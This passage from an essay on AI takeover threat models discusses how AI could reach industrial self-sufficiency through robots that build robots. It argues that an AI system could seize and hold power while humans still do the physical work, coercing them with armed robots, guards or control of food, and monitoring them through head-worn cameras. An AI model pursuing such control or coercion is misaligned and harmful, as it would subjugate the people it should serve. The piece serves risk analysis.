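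This suggests a path in three stages. First, AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. Then robots take over the physical work and build more robots. Each year, American factories add value equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If all of that added value went into new factories, industry could double in roughly two years, or faster if the machines worked through the night. In the third stage, Cotra's tiny self-copying machines could multiply much faster. The last workers might have great leverage until robots could replace them, as in the model of strikes.

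### Ruling people who still do the work

Cotra concedes that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it before becoming self-sufficient, while people still did essential physical work. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies to Vermeer's study that an AI system in control could take as long as it liked to replace the workers, and only then decide whether to keep them alive.

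History supports the objection. Slaveholders depended on the labour of enslaved people and still ruled them for generations. The enslaved people could have ruined any plantation by stopping work together, but armed men punished the first to try. An AI ruler would need a similar means of coercion, such as armed robots, human guards or control of the food supply.

Lee hopes that people would refuse to take orders from a voice in an earpiece. But many delivery drivers already follow an app's instructions all day because it pays them, and an AI ruler might seem much like an ordinary employer. To resist, the workers would have to realise who was in charge, agree that it was dangerous and trust one another enough to stop work together, all while the AI monitored them through cameras on their heads.
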